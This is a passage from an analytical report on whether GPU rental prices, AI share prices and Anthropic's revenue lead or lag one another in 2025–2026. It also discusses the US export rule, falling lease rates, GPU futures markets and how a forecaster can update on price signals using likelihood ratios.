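The growth rates are rough because Anthropic gave figures such as "over $30 billion", and the rent data are monthly. But booked revenue supports the dates. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the last quarter of 2025 and by 132% in the first quarter of 2026, based on Sacra's figures and the first-half total in Mint. On these numbers, rents and revenue began to rise sharply at about the same time, and at most rents had stopped falling a little earlier.

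The order depends on which rental index is used. Ornn's H100 price fell during the first quarter of 2026 and didn't start rising until early May, according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia*. By that measure, rents started rising several months after Anthropic's revenue growth sped up. Silicon Data's H100 index was already rising in January, which fits SemiAnalysis's dates better. SemiAnalysis's own hourly composite didn't change direction.

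Probably no one knew enough in October to push GPU rents up, either. Inc. Russia, citing Reuters, reported that month that Anthropic expected to reach a revenue run rate of $20 billion in 2026, or $26 billion if things went well. Anthropic had passed the higher figure by 6 April. If Anthropic underestimated demand for its own product that much, its suppliers and competitors probably did too.

### A common cause

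Rents and revenue may both have responded to better products. Between the October low and the end of March, Google released Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4. SemiAnalysis attributes much of the demand for chips to Opus 4.6 and to Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers.

Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February, ten weeks after Opus 4.5, and scored five points higher on the ECI. Between early October and early March, the best score of any model rose by 8.3 points, compared with 5.8 points for Epoch's trend line, but it had started about two points below the line. Capability therefore did not speed up as sharply as revenue did. A fairly ordinary improvement on the index may have made coding tools reliable enough for many more people to pay for them.

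When the same event raises both GPU rents and AI revenue, which one appears to rise first can depend on how each is recorded. Suppose a new model comes out on 5 February and customers double their use within two weeks. The lab rents more chips at once, so a survey of February contracts picks up the higher rents. But if the lab calculates its revenue run rate from the last complete month, the February figure includes days before the increase, and only the March figure shows the full effect. Rents would then seem to lead revenue by a month. If the lab had started with spare chips, revenue would have risen first.

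Changes in supply make the comparison even harder. The jump in server prices in January led some operators to delay new clusters, and it would have raised rental rates even if AI use hadn't grown.

Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 are rare direct evidence of how AI use and GPU rents are linked. The company attributed a lower profit margin mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term computing, according to Sacra. This suggests that use had outgrown the chips it had reserved, so it had to rent more at high rates, and that demand from users was pushing rents up. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed before rents turned. It fell to 47% in the same quarter, partly because of price cuts that cost the company about $600 million, while H100 rents were still rising. In September, Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000* reported a record monthly rent for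 a server in that region.

### Do jumps in B200 rents follow model releases?

In April 2026, after Ornn's B200 price had more than doubled in six weeks, the investor Tunguz wrote that every major model release since September 2025 had "preceded or coincided with jumps in B200 pricing". He concluded that newer models need newer chips, but accepted that supply also affects prices.

Frequent model releases make this difficult. Epoch's data include 46 models released on 38 dates between 19 September 2025 and 27 April 2026, a period of 221 days. The table shows how many of those days fell on a release date or soon after one.

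| Releases counted | Days with a release in the past week | Days with a release in the past two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| All 46 models | 76% | 87% |
| Only the 6 that set a new ECI record | 20% | 36% |

If B200 rents had jumped on five random days, there would be a 25% chance that all five came within a week of some model release. If only record-setting models counted, the chance would be about 1 in 2,800. How impressive the pattern is therefore depends almost entirely on which releases count as "major", and Tunguz doesn't define the term. Someone who looks at a chart of rents first will easily remember the releases that fit. Tunguz also doesn't say how soon a jump must follow a release, and when a price doubles in six weeks, almost every earlier release can be said to have preceded a jump.

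Some of the details don't fit well. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 all came out between 13 and 24 November 2025, yet Tunguz says that new supply almost eliminated the B200's price premium over the H200 that month. He also points to GPT-5.5's memory requirements, but OpenAI released that model on 23 April, after most of the rise. OpenAI could have needed the chips earlier to prepare for the launch, but labs get most of their computing through long contracts, and Ornn's index tracks short-term deals.

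The random-date test that Andrews and Farboodi applied to bond yields would show more reliably than a chart whether the B200 rent moves around model releases. A researcher would first choose the releases by a rule that doesn't depend on rents, such as every model that set a new ECI record. They would then calculate the average percentage change in the B200 rent from the day before each release to a week after, and compare it with the same average for thousands of sets of random dates.

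The random dates would have to come from the same months as the real ones. March and April 2026 contained 39% of the release dates but 26% of the days, and B200 rents also rose fastest then. Dates drawn evenly from the whole period would make releases look important even if something else had caused the rise that spring. Shifting the rent data in time, as Andrews and Farboodi also did with yields, would preserve the gaps between releases.

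Even a well-designed test might miss a real effect. If the B200 rent typically changes by 10% in a week for unrelated reasons, the average change across six releases would need to be about 8% to be distinguishable from that noise. Including more releases would lower this threshold, and new ones should keep coming. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that since February 2024, the median model to top the ECI has stayed there for about seven weeks.

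Tunguz also claims that short-term rents lead contract rents by about 90 days. The opposite happened with the H100 in early 2026, when SemiAnalysis's one-year rate rose months before Ornn's short-term price. Tunguz's forecast that the B200 would stay above $5 that summer was more successful, since Digital Citizen put its rent at $5.50 to $5.80 in August.

### Share prices

Share prices are also hard to match with progress in AI. Nvidia's shares fell by 30% between the end of 2024 and 4 April 2025, partly because of the release of DeepSeek R1 in January. The last part of the fall came after the US announced sweeping tariffs on 2 April. By the end of June, the shares had risen 68% from their low.

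AI itself had no comparable setback, so a forecaster who took the fall in Nvidia's shares as a warning about AI would have been wrong within weeks. Gemini 2.5 Pro set a new ECI record on 31 March, and OpenAI's o3 set another on 16 April. The one-year H100 rental rate was the same in the first and second quarters. Anthropic's revenue run rate rose from $1 billion at the start of the year to $5 billion in August, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation*.

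Anyone using Tunguz's method would have found a link even here. Gemini 2.5 Pro came out four days before the low, and Meta's Llama 4 models came out over the following weekend, so someone looking at a chart could easily conclude that new models had caused the fall or ended it. Andrews and Farboodi looked at 30 releases together and found no clear pattern in Nvidia's shares.

In early 2026, share prices seemed to lag. Nvidia's was about $176 in early April, 13% below its level at the end of October, although one-year H100 rents had risen by more than a third and Anthropic's revenue run rate had more than quadrupled. SemiAnalysis noted that shares in the neoclouds CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN were also near the bottom of their recent ranges because investors still expected an eventual oversupply of chips.

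Analysts had noticed the higher demand for chips. According to Parameter, Nvidia's shares cost 15.7 times the next year's expected earnings, below their three-year average of 19.4. At the average multiple, the share price would have been about $218. Investors were paying less than usual for each dollar of expected profit, more likely because they doubted how long the profits would last than because they were unaware of current demand. By the end of September, the price had reached about $228.

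But one could also argue that share prices led. Nvidia's rose by more than 70% between the end of March and the end of September 2025, while H100 rents were still falling and before Anthropic's growth sped up. Share prices led the 2026 boom by several months if investors were anticipating it in 2025, but lagged it by several months if the rise in the summer of 2026 was their response. The dates alone aren't enough to match each rise to a boom.

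### Too few turns to test

There appears to be no published test of whether GPU rents or AI share prices lead or lag capability or adoption. The standard method would be a Granger test, which *LLM as a Risk Manager* (2026), a paper on prediction markets, uses to find markets that move before others. It asks whether past values of one series improve forecasts of another beyond what the second series' own past already provides. For rents and revenue, with two months of history, the equation would be

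yₜ = a + b₁yₜ₋₁ + b₂yₜ₋₂ + c₁xₜ₋₁ + c₂xₜ₋₂ + eₜ

Here y is the monthly growth of revenue, x is the monthly growth of rents and e is the forecast error. If c₁ and c₂ differ clearly from zero, rents help to predict revenue. Swapping x and y tests whether revenue helps to predict rents. The equation uses growth rates because the test assumes series without a trend, and two series that both rise for years will seem related even if they are not.

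SemiAnalysis's public table has ten monthly values for the one-year GPU rental rate, from July 2025 to April 2026. These give nine monthly changes, but the first two serve only as history, which leaves seven to estimate five coefficients. Almost any result would fit so few points, and Anthropic doesn't publish a run rate every month. Rental rates could also pass the test without driving revenue if new models affected both, but affected rental rates slightly sooner.

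Comparing turning points avoids the equation but still leaves too few cases. H100 rents have turned twice. The best ECI score to date can't fall by definition, and both labs' known revenue run rates rose throughout the period, so those series have only sped up or slowed down, mainly in September 2024 for capability and early 2026 for Anthropic's revenue. If rents were equally likely to turn before or after adoption, they would have a 25% chance of turning first both times. The chance of turning first five times in a row would be about 3%, but five turns would take most of a decade at the pace since 2023. The turns would also have to be independent, which two stages of the same boom are not.

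## Why did AI shares and GPU rents diverge in autumn 2026?

In October 2026, Nvidia's shares fell while the cost of renting its chips rose. The shares closed at $210.96 on 23 October, down 7.6% since the start of the month. Asianet Newsable reported that the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius were among the companies hit hardest in two weeks of heavy selling. Investors doubted that spending on data centres would pay off and that neoclouds with large debts could earn enough. On Ornn's index, rents were up 160% since January for the H200 and 120% for the B200. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* reports that the H200's rent was still rising in October.

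AI share prices and GPU rents had both risen over the year as a whole, although they diverged in the autumn. On 23 October, Nvidia's shares were still about 13% above their price at the end of 2025.

### Shares and rents from October to December

Shares fell unevenly. Chip shares rallied in early November, before Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on the 12th. A week later, the main US indexes were at seven-month lows. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang 11 days after he left, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*.

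*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026), an Axios article, reports that the Nasdaq 100 rose by 2.6% on 27 November. *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026), a personal newsletter, reports that the broader Nasdaq Composite rose by 2.3% that day, Anthropic by 11%, CoreWeave by 3.7% and Nvidia by 0.8%. Anthropic closed at $91.88, which implies a close of about $82.80 in the previous session, slightly below the $83 that investors had paid at its listing. SpaceX and SoftBank fell again on 4 December.

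Part of Nvidia's trouble in November had little to do with demand for AI. On 16 November, the US government announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad. Researchers at an investment bank estimated that the rule could cost Nvidia up to $66 billion in sales the following year, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article. That is about 15% of a year's data-centre revenue at Nvidia's latest quarterly rate. Such a loss could lower the share price even if demand for computing rose outside China.

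B200 rents, meanwhile, were well above their September level in early December.

| B200, per hour | Early September | Early December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ornn | $6.38 | $8.92 | +40% |
| SemiAnalysis | $5.52 | $6.62 | +20% |
| Platts | – | $8.24 | – |

Ornn's price was 35% above SemiAnalysis's in April and December, both times after a rapid rise in Ornn's price, but only 16% above it in September. The smaller gap in September makes it more likely that slow-moving asking prices explain the difference.

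### Cheaper tokens and slower spending

Phillips's article compares a rising index of H100 rents with two falling measures of what AI users pay. One is Silicon Data's token expenditure index, which mixes prices with usage. The other is an index from Ramp, which provides businesses with payment cards and expense software. According to the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, Ramp's index tracks what OpenAI and Anthropic charge business customers. Since it covers only those two labs, it can't have fallen merely because customers moved to open-weight models, but it could have fallen because they moved to the labs' cheaper models.

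Phillips attributes the fall in token prices to cheaper open-weight models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. He reports that AI use surged while growth in AI spending slowed sharply, which is possible because spending depends on token prices as well as use.

Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, told Phillips that the companies using AI most were slowing their spending fastest. These companies have had the most practice finding cheap models that are good enough, so their slowdown doesn't suggest that AI disappointed them. But Phillips doesn't say how much their use grew, and Ramp has data only on companies that pay through it.

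InternetUA gives a less favourable description of the same kind of data. It reports that data from Ramp and OpenRouter also show slower growth in token use, while spending stopped growing. If that is right, adoption was slowing, and lower prices only partly explain the weaker spending. OpenAI's run rate was no higher at the end of November than two months earlier, which fits this account.

Some of the shortfall in token spending may have gone into GPU rents. A company that stops paying OpenAI and runs an open-weight model on rented chips spends less on tokens and more on chip time. Such switches would help explain why rents rose as token spending slowed, and would make token bills a poor measure of total AI spending. Neither article shows how many companies switched.

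Higher computing costs and lower token prices did squeeze profits, and Anthropic's profit margin fell in the third quarter of 2026. But Phillips goes too far in concluding from this that the industry is losing money on each sale and that its losses are growing. A chip that produces more tokens per hour can earn its owner more at a lower token price, and Anthropic reported an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion for the first half of the year.

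### The export rule and the fall in rents

Rents fell too in November. The new US rule took effect on the 19th and gave data centres 90 days to comply, according to Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China*. Data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Brazil and elsewhere now need a licence to buy advanced American chips if they supply substantial computing to Chinese customers. Earlier in the month, Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had already told its partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies, although this requirement applied only to new deals.

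Asian data-centre operators that had counted on Chinese tenants began offering their capacity to American customers. Liquid Compute, a New York start-up building an exchange for computing time, put the hourly rent of Nvidia's B300 at $7.72 at the end of October and $7.19 on 24 November, a fall of 7%. The chip still cost 58% more to rent than a year earlier. Ornn's B200 price fell by 8.8% between 8 and 24 November, according to NOWnews.

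The rule probably caused some of this fall in rents. The extra supply reached the market at about the time rents fell, and at least one company cited the restrictions when it put its chips up for sale, according to Jack Duhamel, who runs a marketplace for AI hardware. But Liquid Compute's chief executive, Ronit Jain, said that B300 rents had already fallen during October, before the announcement. Traders might have expected the rule, or something else may have started the fall.

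Ornn's head of markets called the drop a one-off. Silicon Data's head of research said he had seen no evidence of an effect on demand in his firm's prices or in conversations with people in the industry, some of whom work for Compute Exchange, a broker affiliated with Silicon Data. The head of another neocloud, General Compute, guessed that the rule might return about 1 gigawatt of computing capacity to the market, which he thought was too little to cause an extraordinary glut.

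The November fall was also small compared with the earlier rise. If Ornn's B200 price didn't change between 24 November and early December, it was about $9.78 on 8 November, and the fall reversed a quarter of the rise since September.

The rule could eventually push rents up. Freedom Bunker's *Causing Sheer Chaos* (2026), a repost that draws on the Financial Times and Bloomberg, reports that Dell and Supermicro told customers in four Southeast Asian countries that they could no longer ship their orders. Banks also reviewed or paused loans for new data centres in the region, including one of $6.6 billion. Nvidia may send those chips elsewhere, in which case total supply would hardly change. But if it can't find other buyers with enough electricity and space, fewer chips will be running in 2027 than investors had expected.

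### SpaceX cuts its prices

SemiAnalysis told clients in a note on 25 November that SpaceX had cut its asking price for small, short-term clusters of Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300. The price fell by 20% to 35%, from about $15.00–15.50 per GPU-hour to $10–12. Five weeks earlier, according to Waters, Elon Musk had told SpaceX's investors that hyperscalers and smaller companies were pursuing the company "relentlessly" for more computing.

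Even after the cut, SpaceX was asking more than Ornn's price for a B200 and Liquid Compute's for a B300. It had been charging small customers far more than the market rate and now charged them somewhat less. New Street Research, an analysis firm, similarly saw the cut as a move towards the rates that Anthropic and Google already paid rather than a collapse, according to CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026).

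The cut still suggests that SpaceX could no longer fill those clusters at the old price. SpaceX also had reason to find tenants quickly, because it planned to add about 10 gigawatts of computing in 2027, about ten times what General Compute's head thought the export rule might release. IT之家's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which supplied nearly a third of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, could cancel its contract at 90 days' notice from early 2027. Musk said Anthropic would very probably stay and wanted much more capacity, but Anthropic executives had told analysts earlier that month that the agreement wouldn't continue past the middle of 2027.

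### Long leases fell further

The most worrying figures for chip owners were for multi-year leases. When The Information reported on the excess supply on 30 November, some sellers were offering faster delivery and discounts to clear unsold servers. An executive at a company that runs AI models for customers said multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30% to 40% in a few weeks. Eugene Cheah, who had announced the end of the "GPU rental bubble" in 2024, had just agreed three- to five-year leases on two Blackwell chips at up to 20% below October's average.

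SemiAnalysis reported on 4 December that contract rents for the B300 and GB300 fell by 10% in November. For many types of contract, this was the first monthly fall.

| What the price covers | Who reported it | Fall in November |
|---|---|---|
| B300, by the hour | Liquid Compute | 7% |
| B200, on demand | Ornn | 8.8% |
| B300 and GB300, on contract | SemiAnalysis | 10% |
| Two Blackwell chips, three to five years | Cheah | up to 20% |
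| Some of the most advanced chips, several years | One executive | 30–40% |

Rents seem to have fallen more on longer leases, as we would expect if customers had become more pessimistic about later years but still needed as much computing now. Suppose customers expect hourly rents of $8, $6 and $4 over the next three years. Ignoring interest, a fair three-year rate is the average, $6. If they lower their forecasts for the second and third years to $4.50 and $2.50, the three-year rate falls 17%, to $5, while today's rent stays at $8.

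But the two largest falls in the table come from individual customers, while the smaller ones are averages across many prices. Customers who have just got a large discount are more likely to mention it, and "up to 20%" is the best of Cheah's deals. The pattern would be much more convincing if one publisher had found it by comparing the same chips across different lease lengths.

One of the AI companies reselling reserved capacity was a well-known start-up whose main business brought in tens of millions of dollars a month, according to 聯合新聞網's summary of a later report by The Information. Another broker said he had always expected companies to rent out their clusters between training runs, so some of this reselling may be routine.

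Musk disputed that rents were falling in general. On 5 December, he replied to SemiAnalysis that rents for large clusters with fast networks were rising significantly, while those for clusters below about 5,000 GPUs were falling. The Italian investor site Trading Center points out that both statements could be true because they concern different products. According to Investing.com's *Musk*, SemiAnalysis said that the fall in contract rents didn't reflect weak demand.

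Musk also appealed for GB300 chips that SpaceX could rent immediately. He wanted to use them to answer requests to Grok and keep the unrented part of the Colossus 2 data centre for training, according to IT之家's *马斯克在线急租现成的英伟达 GB300 算力，专供 Grok 推理*. This fits his claim, since renting small clusters makes sense if they are getting cheaper and large ones are becoming more valuable. But no published index tracks rents for large clusters, and SpaceX benefits if customers believe they are scarce.

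If he is right, rising rents for large clusters, which labs need mainly for training, would suggest strong investment in future capability. Falling rents for small clusters would suggest either that adoption is growing more slowly or that the supply of computing power to serve it has increased.

### Were the shares wrong?

The optimistic explanation is that demand was strong and shareholders were too pessimistic. If that is right, rents will stay high, chip owners will renew their contracts at higher rates and their shares will recover. Nvidia's revenue was still growing quickly in the quarter to October. At December's rents, a B200 could earn back its purchase price in about nine months, according to Ornn. Rents had also risen faster over the previous year than traders in the market for future rents had expected, according to Silicon Data's head of research.

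The investor Leopold Aschenbrenner took this view furthest. In a letter of 24 November, he argued that other investors were treating GPU rents like the price of any commodity, which falls once producers respond to a shortage. He expected AI systems to speed up the development of better AI, making chip time so valuable that rents would reach hundreds of dollars an hour. His record adds little support to this forecast, because he had lost his hedge fund's money that summer through large bets on AI. He was rebuilding the fund with a big stake in Anthropic.

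The weaker form of the argument does not depend on such an acceleration, but it is hard to reconcile with the slowdown in spending. Customers can't pay ever higher rents unless each chip helps them earn or save more.

### Did the shares foresee lower rents?

If shareholders were selling because they expected the shortage to end, rents for later years should have fallen before current rents, and customers' spending should have weakened. Both seem to have happened in November, after shares fell in October. According to Freedom Bunker, Goldman Sachs' European industrials desk wrote in late November that it had become normal to expect a temporary gap in data-centre orders in 2027.

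Debt would make neoclouds' shares fall by a much larger percentage than the value of their chips. If a neocloud has chips and contracts worth 100 and owes 70, its shares are worth 30. If lower expected rents in later years then reduce the value of the chips and contracts by 17%, to 83, the shares are worth 13, a fall of 57%.

Microsoft was also cutting the number of neoclouds it rents from and building more capacity itself, according to Waters's description of a CNBC report. This would reduce the neoclouds' share of the industry's profit without reducing demand for computing.

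A shortage of electricity could mean that AI share prices and GPU rents were both right. InternetUA mentions fears that Nvidia's customers will receive more chips in the coming years than they can install. Uninstalled chips don't lower rents, but their owners will soon stop ordering more. Rents on working chips would then stay high while chipmakers' expected sales fell. This would also explain how unsold servers could pile up in November while an hour on a running B200 still cost more than in September.

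Investors' foresight is the explanation that best fits the order of events. But share prices were also low in early 2026, when investors expected an oversupply that didn't happen that year. The November figures cover only a few weeks, and the export rule could have caused much of the fall in rents by itself.

### Did lenders push companies into renting?

Tighter credit could explain both the fall in share prices and the rise in GPU rents. If lenders withdrew, neoclouds would face higher interest costs and their shares would fall. Companies that could no longer borrow to buy chips would rent them instead, which would push rents up.

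There is good evidence that credit became dearer for neoclouds. By late November, CoreWeave's bonds yielded about 18%, and insuring its debt against default for five years cost about 13.1% of the insured amount a year. The usual formula for turning that price into a probability of default is

probability = 1 − e^(−5s/(1 − R))

where s is the yearly cost and R is the share of their money that lenders expect to recover. With R at the customary 40%, the result is about 67%, close to the 68% that Freedom Bunker reports. It overstates the real danger because sellers of such insurance also charge for bearing risk. If a third of the price were such a charge, the probability would be about 52%, which is still very high.

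Some companies could still borrow. The British neocloud Nscale increased its debt from $137 million to $5.5 billion between the end of June and the end of September. In October, Musk said SpaceX had secured $40 billion of debt to buy GPUs and expand its data centres. In November, banks were still arranging CoreWeave's Meta-backed loan of more than $4 billion.

There is much less evidence for the second half of the argument, that borrowers turned to renting. None of these reports identifies a company that gave up buying chips and rented them instead. The stalled Asian loans were for companies that planned to rent chips out. The banks hesitated because of the export rule, and rents were already falling by then.

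It is unclear whether rents rose faster during the credit squeeze. Ornn's B200 price rose by 29% between April and early September and by 40% in the next three months, so its growth sped up. SemiAnalysis's price rose by 50% and then 20% over the same periods, so its growth slowed. If companies were renting because they couldn't borrow, leases of several years should also have become more expensive, since they are the closest substitute for buying a chip. But the prices of these leases apparently fell the most in November. Credit probably explains much of the fall in neocloud shares, but there is little evidence that it raised rents.

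### Were profits moving to the model makers?

Investors might also have sold chip companies because they expected labs to keep more of AI's profits. Altimeter trimmed its chip holdings while asking for Anthropic shares, and on 27 November Anthropic gained far more than Nvidia or CoreWeave. Both events fit this explanation. If this explanation is right, labs' margins should rise as rents fall, and labs' shares should do better than chipmakers' for months.

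Until November, profits seemed to be moving away from the labs, which were paying more for short-term computing and charging less for tokens. Anthropic's shares had also dropped by about 15% from their first-day close before rebounding. Waters attributes the rebound to a belief that OpenAI was losing customers to Anthropic, which would move profits from one lab to the other without reducing Nvidia's. If the November fall in rents continued, both labs would benefit from lower computing costs unless their price war forced them to pass the savings on to customers.

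### Capability and the open questions

Changes in AI capability don't help much in choosing between these explanations. The best ECI score rose by only 0.8 points between the end of April and the end of August 2026, compared with almost 5 points on Epoch's trend of 14 a year. Yet Nvidia's shares gained about 30% between early April and the end of September. OpenAI released GPT-6 in September, and the shares fell the following month. If anything, shares and capability moved in opposite directions, but the ECI data end on 1 September, so they don't cover the sell-off.

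AI shares could have fallen even if AI kept improving, because lower expected GPU rents, higher borrowing costs and lost sales in China could each hurt chip companies. Aschenbrenner's forecast, by contrast, depends on AI capability accelerating, which should eventually show up in tests.

In early December, it was still unclear whether rents had fallen because of a temporary release of Asian capacity or because of weaker demand. The export rule's 90-day period ends on 17 February 2027, and SpaceX was offering the H200s that Anthropic might give up from early that year. If the rule was the main cause, rents on long leases should recover once American customers have absorbed the extra chips. If rents keep falling after that and token spending stays flat, the shareholders who sold in October will seem to have judged demand better than the customers who were still paying record rents.

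## How much should a forecaster change a forecast after a price move?

A forecaster doesn't need to know whether the shareholders who sold in October 2026 were right. It is enough to estimate how much more often AI shares fall like that before a slowdown in adoption than at other times. This number is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(signal | slowdown)/P(signal | no slowdown)

The top is the share of slowdowns that the signal precedes, and the bottom is the share of other periods in which it appears anyway. To update a forecast, the forecaster turns the old probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), and multiplies:

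new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

In hypothetical example 5, a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that adoption will slow within a year. AI shares fall sharply before 50% of slowdowns and in 25% of other years, so the likelihood ratio is 2. After such a fall, the odds of a slowdown rise from 0.25 to 0.5, a probability of 33%.

| | Adoption slows | Adoption doesn't slow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
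| Shares fall | 10 | 20 (false alarms) | 30 |
| Shares don't fall | 10 (missed turns) | 60 | 70 |

Suppose shares fall in 30 of 100 years, and adoption slows in 10 of those 30 years and in 10 of the other 70. A forecaster should then raise the estimated chance of a slowdown from 20% to 33% if shares fall, and lower it to 14% if they don't. The signal is useful even though two-thirds of its warnings are false. It changes the forecast much less for an unlikely event. Shares are twice as likely to fall in a year when adoption slows as in a year when it doesn't, and the same ratio would raise a 2% forecast only to about 4%.

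People easily confuse the rates that go into this calculation with the probability it produces. The 53% crash rate that Greenwood and colleagues found is the share of large run-ups that were followed by a crash. It can't be used as the numerator of the ratio, which is the share of crashes that came after a large run-up.

### Estimating the two rates

The 50% and 25% in the example are invented. To replace them with real rates, a forecaster has to define the event and the signal before looking at the data. In November 2026, by one account, AI use was surging while growth in spending on it slowed sharply, so whether adoption had slowed depended on whether the forecaster measured it by use or by spending.

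The signal needs an index, a size of price move and a period that are fixed in advance. Ornn's B200 price fell by 8.8% in 16 days in November, so anyone who now defines the signal as a fall of at least 8% within three weeks has picked a threshold that this fall only just meets. The choice of index matters too, since two measures of H100 rents moved in opposite directions in early 2026.

The forecaster then counts every signal, including those forgotten because nothing followed, and every slowdown that came without warning. A fall that lasts two months should count as one signal. The forecaster also needs to test the rule on data from after settling on it. Someone who tries 20 independent, worthless signals, each with a 5% chance of looking significant by luck, has a 64% chance of finding at least one that does.

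The AI era offers very little to count, since H100 rents have had only two major turns. Even a much longer record would leave the ratio uncertain. If the signal appeared before a of m slowdowns and in b of n other periods, an approximate 95% range for the ratio runs from

ratio × e^(−1.96s) to ratio × e^(1.96s), where s = √(1/a − 1/m + 1/b − 1/n)

Suppose the signal had appeared in two of four slowdowns and three of 12 other periods. The estimated ratio is again 2, but the range runs from 0.5 to 8. A forecaster who started at 20% could end between 11% and 67%, so it isn't clear whether the signal should raise or lower the forecast. With ten times as many cases in the same proportions, the final forecast would be between 24% and 44%.

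A forecaster can avoid overreacting to a short record by adding two imaginary cases, one with the signal and one without, to both the slowdowns and the other years. If the signal appeared before the only slowdown on record and in one of four other years, the raw rates are 1/1 and 1/4, a ratio of 4. With the imaginary cases, the rates become 2/3 and 2/6, and the ratio drops to 2.

The forecaster should also account for what is already public. The new US export rule would probably have lowered rents in November 2026 whether or not demand was weakening. If, once the rule was known, rents would have fallen in 80% of slowdowns and 70% of other cases, the likelihood ratio is only 1.14, and a 20% forecast of a slowdown should rise to 22%.

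Several signals may contain little more information than one. If Nvidia's shares, CoreWeave's shares and GPU rents all fall, and each fall has a likelihood ratio of 2 for a slowdown, multiplying the ratios gives 8 and raises a 20% forecast of a slowdown to 67%. But multiplying them is correct only if the three falls are independent once we know whether a slowdown is coming. If one piece of news caused all three, the forecast should be much closer to 33%, the result of counting only one of them.

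### Prices that are already forecasts

Futures on GPU rents would give forecasters more direct information than a signal, because the two sides of a futures contract agree today on a price for a later month. If the contract settles in cash, one side pays the other the difference between the agreed price and a rental index in that month.

CME Group planned to start trading futures on the H100 and the B200 on 5 October 2026. According to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), each contract covers the rental of one chip for 730 hours, about a month. At SemiAnalysis's December rent of $6.62 an hour, a B200 contract would be worth roughly $4,800.

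Campbell reported in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that CME didn't get approval in time. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, had asked the public in August whether such contracts could work at all. The request proposed no rules, as Larsen, Littman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Great Question. Let’s Break It Down*. The regulator had more than 100 responses by 29 October, according to Srinivasan (2026) in *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*. There was no sign of approval by early December.

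Futures on GPU rents opened first in Europe. On 3 December, Compute Desk (2026), which publishes rental indexes, announced that futures based on four of them were open for trading on an exchange regulated in Cyprus. Only professional members can trade there. Prediction markets also offered bets on rents. Bautzer (2026) reported in *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* that Terry Duffy, CME's chief executive, had complained that CME's contract faced a long review although the prediction market Kalshi already had a similar product.

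| Contract | Basis | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CME futures | Silicon Data's H100 and B200 indexes | Planned, no sign of US approval |
| ICE futures | Ornn's indexes | Planned |
| Architect futures | Compute Desk's index | Planned |
| Nodal Exchange futures | Compute Desk's index | Planned |
| Futures on the Cyprus-regulated exchange | Compute Desk's H100, H200, B200 and B300 indexes | Open to professionals |
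| Kalshi | A product similar to CME's, according to Duffy | On offer by August |
| Polymarket bets | Silicon Data's prices | On offer by spring |

Compute Desk's announcement gives no trading volumes for the three that are open, so it is unclear how actively people trade them. A price that comes from a handful of trades may reflect one person's opinion.

Lease prices also imply a rough forecast of rental rates. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) gives typical rates of $2.44 an hour for a one-year H100 lease and $1.73 for a three-year one. Ignoring interest, renting year by year costs the same as the three-year lease only if the rate in the second and third years averages about $1.38, 44% less than in the first. Some of that gap is a discount for the longer commitment, so it overstates the fall that providers expect.

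A prediction market can give a probability directly. If a contract pays $1 when the H100 index is above $3 in June, and it trades at 30 cents, traders as a group seem to put the chance at about 30%. Options can provide similar information about shares. Suppose the right to buy an Nvidia share for $200 next June costs $3 more than the right to buy one for $210. A trader who buys the $200 option and sells the $210 one pays $3, then receives $10 if the share ends above $210 and nothing if it ends below $200. That price makes sense if the chance of the share ending above roughly $205 is about 30%.

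### Why a futures price isn't a pure forecast

For a storable good such as gold, the futures price mostly equals today's price plus the cost of storing and financing the gold until delivery. Otherwise traders could profit by buying gold, storing it and selling futures. Nobody can store GPU time, so GPU futures prices can differ from current rental rates by any amount and depend much more on expectations.

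Forward prices for GPU rentals also include a risk premium. A neocloud with large debts might accept a fixed $6.30 an hour for a month in which it expects to earn $7, because earning much less than that could bankrupt it. An AI company planning a training run might pay $7.70 for the same month to be sure of its costs. The price depends on which group is more eager to trade and on how much speculators charge for taking the other side.

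If current rents and the futures price are both $7, traders may still expect rents to change, because the futures price can include a premium. They would expect rents of $7.78 if the futures price were 10% below their forecast, or $6.36 if it were 10% above. Xing thinks electricity is the best guide to the premium because, like GPU time, it can't be stored. In a model of electricity futures that Xing cites, the futures price tends to exceed the expected electricity price when sudden upward spikes are likely. Indebted neoclouds could instead push GPU futures below expected rents.

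The premium can also change without any change in the outlook. If lenders start requiring neoclouds to lock in their future income, the neoclouds will sell futures and the price will fall, even if nobody has become more pessimistic about AI. Option prices have the same problem, because people will pay extra for protection against a crash.

### Contracts on chips that age

A futures contract needs a standard product, and chips don't stay standard for long. If an exchange lists an H100 contract for 2029, H100 rentals may be so rare by then that a few deals would determine the settlement price. If the exchange switches the contract to a newer chip before it expires, traders no longer hold what they agreed to trade. Separate contracts for each chip avoid that switch but divide traders among several small markets.

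Futures prices for distant dates are also harder to interpret because chips age. If the H100's rent would normally fall by about 30% a year, in line with the cost of new computing, it would be about a third of today's level after three years. A three-year futures price at half of today's rent would therefore suggest strong demand.

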